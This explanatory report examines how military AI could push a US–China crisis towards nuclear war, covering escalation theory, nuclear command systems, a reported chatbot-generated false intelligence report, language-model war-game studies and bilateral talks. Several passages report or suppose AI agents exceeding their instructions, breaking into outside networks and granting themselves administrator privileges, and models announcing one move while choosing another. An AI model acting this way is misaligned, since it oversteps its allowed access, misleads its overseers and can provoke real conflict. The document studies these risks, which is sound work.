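# Bilateral talks on AI and nuclear escalation: how risk is defined, what past agreements teach and what can be verified

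## What are governments trying to prevent when they talk about military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images, merging intelligence reports, proposing targets or steering a drone that has lost contact with its operator. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reports in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in it while they modernise their nuclear forces. Diplomats chiefly want to prevent software from starting a war between nuclear powers that neither government intended, or from turning a limited war nuclear, by misreading events, hurrying a decision or attacking the wrong target.

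The United States and China are the main case because they have nuclear weapons, could fight each other over Taiwan and, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute, lead the world in developing and spreading AI. They have held official talks on the subject on and off since 2024.

### Escalation by choice, by misjudgement and by accident

In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND define escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Because thresholds depend on perception, the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target simply because they suited the job. Serbian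 and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation of the war.

Suppose that Norra and Sund, two invented neighbours with nuclear weapons, both claim an island, and that Norra's navy blockades it. Sund's leaders conclude that their garrison will run out of food within a week and order a missile attack on a Norran warship. This is deliberate escalation, since they know that the first sinking will take the conflict to a new stage and accept this because they expect Norra to back down. AI could contribute if, for example, a forecasting program had estimated an 80 per cent chance of a Norran retreat. The remedy is deterrence, which means that Norra has to persuade Sund in advance that an attack would do it too much harm or achieve too little.

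Norra replies by destroying a radar on Sund's coast that guides anti-ship missiles, and its admirals consider this a measured response. But the radar also feeds the network that warns Sund of nuclear attack, so to Sund's leaders this looks like an attempt to blind the country before a larger strike. The escalation is inadvertent because Norra meant to hit the radar but did not realize Sund would see it this way. Specialists call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A targeting program that ranked the radar by its value in the naval fight, with no data on its nuclear role, would have made the mistake more likely even while working exactly as designed.

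Deterrence is little help here, since a threat cannot restrain someone who does not know there is a choice to make. The RAND team recommends that each side work out where the thresholds lie and state them. Its historical example is Korea in 1950, when the American-led UN command drove into the North after dismissing the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing's warnings had been too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed them. But governments also have a reason to stay vague, because naming a threshold can reveal a weakness.

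That night a Norran patrol drone classifies a Sund ferry as a missile boat and sinks it. This escalation is accidental because the act itself was a mistake, and nobody in Norra wanted to attack a ferry. Accidental escalation can also result from mechanical failures, navigation errors, or subordinates who misunderstand or ignore their leaders' wishes. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Testing, training and strict rules on when forces may fire make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.

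As the London case shows, an accident can provoke a deliberate reply. Sund's leaders must guess whether Norra meant to sink the ferry or destroy the radar, and what it meant by the attack it intended. The remedies can also interfere with each other. Norra might convince Sund so fully that it wants to avoid a wider war that Sund feels free to attack again. The RAND team associates this risk with reassurance in general.

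CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reasonably objects that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This weakens the case for worrying about a machine that starts a war by itself, but it applies much less to the Korean pattern, in which leaders authorised every step and still got a larger war than they expected. Most worries about AI in nuclear affairs also concern leaders who give real orders based on bad information.

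### Crisis stability and the second strike

The danger of Sund's guess depends on what Sund stands to lose by waiting. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines crisis stability as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Crisis stability depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

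Suppose Sund has 100 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. The ten survivors could still devastate ten cities, so Norra gains nothing by attacking, and Sund can wait for better information about the radar. Now suppose Norra uses AI to sift satellite images and sonar recordings, learns to track Sund's mobile missiles and submarines, and could destroy 99 warheads. Missile defences might stop the one that remains. Norra may feel bolder, and Sund's generals will tell their leaders to fire before their weapons are destroyed. Sund would face the same pressure if it believed its forces were this exposed, even if the true figure were lower.

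This danger still looks distant for the largest arsenals. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, hardened silos and scattered airbases almost at once, and SIPRI expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. China's arsenal falls somewhere between these two groups. Worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which will probably become more autonomous, is likely one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

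A state that doubts its second strike can build more warheads, or it can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this. The posture protects the missiles, but it gives leaders less time to decide and makes them rely heavily on the sensors and on the people and programs that interpret the data.

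### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. The European Leadership Network (2025), a London-based security think tank, cautions that governments keep most of the details secret and that the systems differ with each state's forces and doctrine. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers primarily to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers a whole infrastructure, from monitoring to the management of forces. If an American and a Chinese official both promised to keep AI out of NC3, they might therefore be promising different things.

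The American system is the best documented. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, describes a process that starts with surveillance by infrared satellites and radars around the world. Analysts then correlate the sensor data with intelligence and check the resulting warning by voice conference with the sensor sites. AI suits this warning stage because the task is to find a faint pattern in a large amount of data. It could give leaders extra minutes by detecting an attack faster, but it could also raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to pass the alarm on.

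The next stage is assessment, which means deciding whether the attack is real. The United States looks for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, and the commander of North American air defence adds a personal judgement. AI could combine the sources and estimate the probability of an attack, but using a single model for both would make them less independent, since one flaw could corrupt both. The model would also have little training data, because there have been so few nuclear crises. The useful question at this stage is often about intentions, and AI may be bad at inferring why someone launched a missile even if it is good at predicting where the missile will land, which follows from physics.

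In the United States, France and Russia, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons; China may require a collective body to authorise use. AI can affect this decision without having the authority to make it. Leaders rely on a briefing, and software may have selected the facts in it, drafted the options and predicted the enemy's response. SIPRI sees the main danger in this erosion of the conditions for human judgement, more than in the removal of humans from the decision.

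Orders then travel to submarines, missile crews and bombers over land lines, undersea cables, aircraft and satellites. The U.S. Department of Defense wants this network to deliver every authorised order, even after a nuclear attack, and to block every unauthorised one. AI could help operators reroute messages around damaged links or spot an intruder, but an adversary could also use AI to find a way into the network. An attack on a satellite that carries both conventional and nuclear traffic would repeat Norra's mistake with the radar.

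### Decision support, autonomous weapons and AI agents

Most of the AI in that sequence is decision-support software, which gathers or interprets information or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. SIPRI divides such systems by function. A descriptive system would show Sund's commanders a map of Norran ships, a predictive one would estimate where the ships will be tomorrow, and a prescriptive one would propose which to attack. Even the map can influence a commander's decision through what it highlights and leaves out. The best-known weakness of these systems is automation bias, the user's tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny, which gets worse when time is short or the machine's reasoning is opaque.

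Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without a further human order. The drone that sank the ferry was a weapon of this kind. Some delivery vehicles for nuclear weapons may also have a degree of autonomy. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater craft, will reportedly operate autonomously after deployment. Decision support gives a person a chance to question the machine's output before an attack, but most of the safeguards on an autonomous weapon have to come earlier, in design, testing and the limits that commanders set on where it may operate.

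General-purpose AI agents could cause an international incident even if no military deploys them. These are programs, usually built on large language models, that pursue a goal through many steps using ordinary software tools. Companies build them mostly for civilian customers. A criminal group could use an agent to attack a power grid, or an agent could exceed its instructions and break into a foreign network. In either case, the victim might blame the government of the country the agent came from.

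The talks between Washington and Beijing mix all three, and specialists disagree about where to begin. CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable issue because both governments want strategic stability and want to avoid unintended escalation. An essay from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the clearest early opportunity is preventing misuse by non-state actors, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The choice matters because a safeguard for one kind of system may be useless for another. For example, a promise that a human will decide on nuclear use would not stop an AI agent that is out of control in a hospital network.

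### What an agreement asks of a state

Under a confidence-building measure, a state agrees to share information or answer calls from another state. Such measures are usually voluntary and limit no weapons. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence-policy magazine, puts the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 in the same category. These measures are easy to join and nearly as easy to leave. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped supplying data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement.

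A rule of behaviour goes further than a confidence-building measure because it limits what a state may do with weapons it keeps. The 2024 statement in which the United States and China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is one such rule. To honour it, a government has to apply it in its orders, training and equipment. The two categories overlap. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which War on the Rocks counts as a confidence-building measure, set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other.

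Under arms control, the most demanding of these bargains, a state accepts limits on the number, type or use of its weapons and usually lets the other side check that it is complying, which diplomats call verification. Arms control is in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic (in practice, long-range) nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not formally answered a Russian offer to observe the central limits for another year. Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that Moscow would respect them for as long as the United States did, but either government can change its policy overnight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons.

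The obvious successor would include China, whose growing arsenal the United States now calls a priority. But the day after the expiry, China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage. AI adds other difficulties. It has many civilian and military uses, cheating would be hard to detect, and neither power wants to reveal its capabilities or limit a technology whose military value it cannot yet estimate. The present talks are therefore more likely to produce confidence-building measures and rules of behaviour.

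### Track 1 and Track 2

Only governments can make these commitments, and talks between their officials are called Track 1. Track 2 talks are between experts without government authority. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes one example, in which Brookings and Tsinghua CISS spent five years convening American and Chinese specialists in neutral countries to discuss AI in national security. Experts in Track 2 talks can try out a definition or a scenario without committing anyone, but nothing they agree on binds a navy or a missile force. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, acknowledges these exchanges but argues that the intensity of the competition makes official diplomacy essential.

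Official talks between the United States and China have often lapsed. For example, a round on nuclear weapons in November 2023 led to no sustained dialogue. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren look for a more durable model in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such a forum can last if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and gives each side a practical or strategic reason to keep attending.

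## How could AI turn a crisis between nuclear powers into a war?

AI could push a crisis towards war by giving leaders false information, leading people to trust its output too much, leaving them less time to decide, finding the missiles a state relies on for retaliation, or breaking into a network in a way that looks like an attack. In all five cases, a person could still give the order to fire. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. False information and misplaced trust have already led to one reported near miss, while the evidence that AI could find hidden missiles is mostly forecasts.

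### False intelligence and the Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI. The story relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated answered CNN's questions.

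Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes how the episode unfolded in the spring, during the American war with Iran. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo list. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

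The formatting may have done as much harm as the original error. Commanders are used to relying on documents of this kind, as Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out. They normally have reason to, because the format suggests that an analyst has weighed the sources. In this case, it hid the fact that a chatbot had done much of that work. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air.

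Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and discovered the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but the other accounts credit officials who reviewed the report, and the newspaper may have garbled CNN's wording. None of these accounts explains why anyone looked again. If a routine check caught the error, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if someone just happened to be curious, the next false report could get through.

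CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One of its sources called the report “entirely false” and said it “almost started a war”. The claim about war may be too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. Beijing was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. An armed boarding during a regional war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted. It could have led to inadvertent escalation if Washington saw the boarding as a lawful search for nuclear parts while Beijing saw it as an attack on an innocent ship.

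The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. AI adds speed and volume, since one analyst with a chatbot can turn raw material into a finished report with very little help. One source told CNN that “AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster.” Outlook India, drawing on the same reporting, adds that hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, have turned up elsewhere in the American intelligence community. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying the output.

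China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), could make the same mistake. In 2026 two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions all along the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the American security company Recorded Future, raises a problem particular to China, which is that PLA analysts may use models built to conform with Communist Party ideology. Such a model might repeat what the Party already believes about American intentions during a crisis, when analysts most need to know whether those beliefs are true.

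An outsider can also fake the evidence. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света*, Erin Dumbacher recalls two deepfakes (convincing recordings made or altered with AI). One, in 2022, showed Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their arms. Another, in 2023, led people to believe that Russia's president had announced a full mobilisation. Neither changed the course of the war, but Dumbacher worries that a better forgery could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state, even for a few minutes, that an enemy was about to strike. The forger could be a group with no ties to either government that wanted Norra and Sund to fight.

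### Trust in the machine, and two earlier false alarms

A false report causes harm when somebody acts on it. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials described growing pressure to produce intelligence quickly. In a related problem, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American planners of the strikes on Iran overlooked a note that identified one target as a school. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional US military procedure that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

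Senior leaders are also vulnerable. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* discusses several biases that affect decisions about war, including the illusion of validity, the tendency to feel sure of a judgement because the evidence forms a coherent story, even when that evidence is weak. Language models are very good at producing coherent stories, so a leader with this bias may find a chatbot's summary more convincing than the untidy intelligence behind it. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that current systems could amplify such biases and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

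A Cold War false alarm shows how independent evidence can help people reject a convincing computer warning. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert and fighters took off, but officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes.

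On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported one American missile and then four more. Its satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. Petrov, the officer who held back the alarm, had no proof that it was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and might be faulty.

The officers in 1979 could check sensors that the faulty display had not affected, and Petrov could compare the alarm with his own idea of what an attack would look like. Commanders who received the report on the Chinese ship could do neither, because the chatbot had already mixed its mistake with the secret intelligence. The earlier false alarms could also be disproved within minutes, when no missiles appeared on radar, but a false claim about a ship's cargo or an enemy's intentions can circulate for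 weeks.

Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in every 10,000 events that Sund's warning system examines is a real attack. The system catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Out of a million events, 100 would be attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, because 0.1 per cent of 999,900 harmless events is still a large number. The probability that an alert is real is therefore

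99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent.

Now Sund adds a second detector of the same quality that works on a different physical principle. It will confirm 98 of the 99 real alerts and, by chance, about one of the 1,000 false ones. When both detectors agree, the attack is real about 99 per cent of the time. But if the second detector repeats the first one's errors, perhaps because both rely on the same AI model, it will confirm all 1,000 false alarms too, and the share of confirmed alerts that are real will stay at 9 per cent. Even if a shared flaw makes it repeat only one in ten of the false alarms, the two will agree on about 100 false alarms and 98 real attacks, so an alert confirmed by both will be real only about half the time. When the analyst on the Chinese ship used AI a second time, it repeated the first answer in a more official form and added no evidence.

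The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. If one event in 100 were an attack, a single alert would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Leaders in a crisis have good reason to raise their estimate of that likelihood, but false information can also lead them to raise it. Suppose a false intelligence report convinces Sund's leaders that Norra is preparing to strike, and they raise their estimate to one in 100 when the true figure is still one in 10,000. They will treat an alert that has a 9 per cent chance of being real as if it had a 91 per cent chance. The false report makes a false alert more believable, and the alert then seems to confirm the report, so leaders can miss two errors that people might have caught separately.

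### Less time to decide

AI could give leaders more time to check whether an alarm is real. Suppose Sund's sensors detect a Norran missile 25 minutes before it lands, analysts need five minutes to assess the signal, and Sund's crews need eight minutes to launch. If Sund wants to fire before the missile arrives, its leaders have 12 minutes to decide. Software that assesses the signal in one minute would give them four more minutes, perhaps enough to wait for data from a second sensor or to telephone Norra.

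Sund's leaders may lose those minutes if Norra moves its missile submarines closer to their coast. Conventional fighting may also speed up as both sides use AI to find and strike targets, so that Sund's leaders are still discussing the destroyed radar when they hear about the sunken ferry. Slovic and Lin count faster escalation spirals among the dangers of current AI. A leader who falls behind events has to approve plans that others have prepared, with little chance to ask what the other side meant by its last move.

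Some Chinese military researchers expect AI to speed up nuclear decisions most in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The figure comes from a scenario, not from a system the United States is known to have built. It is hard to see why a president facing an incoming attack would give up a quarter of an hour of thinking time. Speed would matter more to an attacker hunting mobile missiles, because a launcher a satellite has just found may soon move, so the 90-second scenario makes most sense as part of a wider fear of an American first strike.

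Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is “clearly taking a back seat” at the Pentagon, which has so far concentrated on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from hackers.

This is only partly reassuring, because nuclear decisions draw on ordinary intelligence. The false report on the Chinese ship, for example, contained a claim about nuclear weapons but came from outside the nuclear command system. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything a leader relies on to decide whether to launch (quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire :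 l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, 2026).

China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that Beijing is developing early-warning systems that would let it launch on warning, which gives it more reason to use AI to process the data used to decide on nuclear use. Chinese experts are still debating the weaknesses of using AI this way. If China and a nuclear rival both adopted launch on warning with AI-assisted sensors, each country's safety would depend on the other's false-alarm rate as well as its own, because a retaliatory launch set off by a false alarm would look like a first strike to the other side.

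### AI that finds hidden missiles

The New York Times remarks came from an investigation published on 23 November 2026. Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials. The Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster, leaving China too few to retaliate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that these risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the concern.

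China's smaller arsenal helps to explain the concern. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated in July that China had about 600 warheads, while press reports in November put the figure at about 620. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 and keep more in reserve. China is adding warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. It is also spreading its forces out. It has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

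Chinese researchers see AI as an opportunity as well as a threat. Some studies in Buckley's review examine how it could help China's ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past enemy defences. SIPRI (2026) finds that Chinese experts worry AI will weaken deterrence and intensify arms races, while China pursues capabilities like those of the United States. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as central to the PLA's ambition to match or exceed the American military by mid-century.

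All this is good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping believes. The investigation contains no official statement from Beijing, and military researchers everywhere have some interest in describing threats that justify their budgets. As La Nouvelle Tribune points out, the investigation also does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles, particularly mobile or hidden ones.

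There are strong reasons to think that destroying a nuclear power's ability to retaliate will remain difficult, even with AI. In *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI might in principle undermine a second strike by locating submarines and mobile launchers, disabling command networks or improving missile defences. But even the best sensors may have trouble finding a missile parked under a bridge or distinguishing a submarine from the ocean's background noise. The defender would also adapt, as nuclear powers have always done.

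Having many launchers also helps protect the defender against a first strike. Suppose Sund puts each of its 100 warheads on a separate launcher. If Norra has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, and each attempt is independent, it has only about one chance in 38,000 of destroying them all. At 99 per cent per launcher, that chance rises to 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent to about 90 per cent. Better tracking would therefore hardly improve Norra's chance of destroying every launcher until the tracking was nearly perfect, when further small improvements would raise it a great deal. In practice, however, the attempts would not be independent. A stolen list of hiding places could expose many launchers at once, and a decoy that worked against Norra's software once might work everywhere.

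Fear that AI will find a country's missiles can cause trouble long before the technology works. If Sund believes that Norra can find its missiles in their garrisons, it will send them out onto the roads early in a crisis. Norra's satellites will then detect nuclear missiles on the move, and its analysts will have to judge whether Sund is protecting them or preparing to fire. The New York Times suggests that the same fear could make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. Washington would find it hard to reassure Beijing, because revealing what American AI cannot find would also show Beijing where to hide its missiles.

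### An intrusion that looks like an attack

A state may also fear for the networks that carry its warnings and orders. China Brief reports that Chinese experts think AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. An AI agent could cause similar alarm even if no government intended an attack. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing.

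Suppose a Norran company sets an AI agent to work on a difficult technical task during the crisis over the island. The agent looks for computing power or data, exploits a weakness in the network of a satellite operator in Sund and gives itself administrator privileges. The operator happens to carry some of Sund's military traffic, including messages from its early-warning radars. Sund's security staff discover a Norran intruder who could read or cut off those messages.

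They cannot tell from this what the intruder is meant to do, because a spy, a saboteur and a malfunctioning agent may all begin by gaining access and trying to keep it. Sund's leaders will also suspect, as they did over the radar, that Norra wants to blind them. When they call Norra, its government may truthfully deny knowing about the intrusion, but a guilty government would deny it too. An agent can also copy itself or move between machines faster than investigators can follow, so the number of affected systems may still be growing while diplomats talk.

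This is the most speculative of the five dangers. Governments try to isolate their most sensitive nuclear networks from the internet, and neither company reported that its agents had reached one. But the Stuxnet computer worm reached Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no direct internet connection, probably on a portable drive. Entanglement also makes some commercial networks sensitive, and a satellite company may not know that its customer's traffic matters to a nuclear force. Sund would probably treat the intrusion as a crime or as espionage in a quiet month, but it might not do so a week into a blockade.

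### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers cannot stage a real nuclear crisis, so several teams have put language models in charge of invented or simulated states. The results support a narrower conclusion than the usual summary, which is that AI systems are more trigger-happy than humans in war games. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former American arms control officials, gives that summary.

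In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional nations and had copies of the same language model run all of them. On each of 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. No company would sell that version to a defence ministry as a finished adviser, so its behaviour is better evidence of the value of the extra training than of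 how models would behave in military use.

This experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared people with language models. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the teams' decisions. Humans and models showed considerable agreement on the broad course of action but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model was used and how it was asked for a decision. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models are a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader will behave.

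The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), led by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, tested seven models with separate questions instead of a long game. Its 400 expert-written scenarios covered escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Two governments that used different models, or asked the same model about different countries, could therefore receive different advice about similar crises without knowing why.

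Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (one for limited or battlefield use) in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw, even under acute pressure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This result bears directly on fears about shorter decision times.

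The 95 per cent figure comes from 21 games among three models under one set of rules, so it is not an estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. The rules gave the players a ladder of escalation that included nuclear weapons, and a language model trained on decades of thrillers and strategic theory may escalate because the ladder suggests a story in which that happens. The games had no real casualties, so the players lacked the dread that has restrained actual leaders. Human war games have no real casualties either, but human players at least know what it would mean to lose a family or a country. Companies have also replaced the models in these studies with newer ones, which may behave differently.

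A more basic difficulty is that the experiments mostly test AI that makes the decision itself, whereas in most of the plausible routes to war a leader decides and AI only advises. The experiments are most useful as evidence about the advice, since they show that it can vary with the model, the wording, the country and the deadline. Whether leaders would follow it is a separate question. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a paper for a British conference in June 2026, argues that decision-support systems may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. To test that claim directly, researchers could give some teams of experienced officials an AI adviser and others none, make the adviser wrong in some of the crises, and count how often each team notices before it orders an attack.

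## How have the United States and China talked about AI, and what have they agreed?

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI in two periods, first under President Biden in 2023 and 2024 and then under President Trump from May 2026. In the first period, the two governments stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the second, they have agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and, according to the American side, reached an unwritten understanding that humans will take part in major military decisions. Diplomats and security officials ran the first talks, while the second grew out of trade negotiations in which the Treasury represents the United States, and this affects what the two governments can settle there.

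### From Woodside to Lima

The official talks began when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times describes the meeting as the first high-level discussion between the two countries about the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about creating an emergency line, and the leaders authorised their officials to start talks the following year. The leaders also agreed to restore military contacts that Beijing had cut off in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

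American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, including systems that escape human control.

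Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this worry as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American rules that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, an American who led AI policy at the State Department, so the Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently. But Beijing's summary of the meeting also recorded a protest about American restrictions, which suggests that the delegation did change the subject.

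Each delegation had reason to find the other evasive. The Americans regarded chip controls as a non-negotiable national security policy. The Chinese considered the controls the most harmful thing the United States was doing in AI, and saw a proposal to limit the technology as another measure of the same kind. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

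The Geneva group never held a second round, but six months after the first, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers that decision and not the sensors and networks around it, so the Los Angeles Times goes too far in summarising it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

The Lima talks probably produced an agreement where the Geneva talks had not because the promise required little of either country. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, China gave up no capability it was known to want, and the two sides could leave their arguments about chips and runaway AI unresolved. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

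### The gap after Lima

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. For about a year and a half the two governments announced no further AI talks, but they did talk about trade. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles economic relations with Washington, first met in May 2025 to calm a tariff war, and their teams kept meeting after that.

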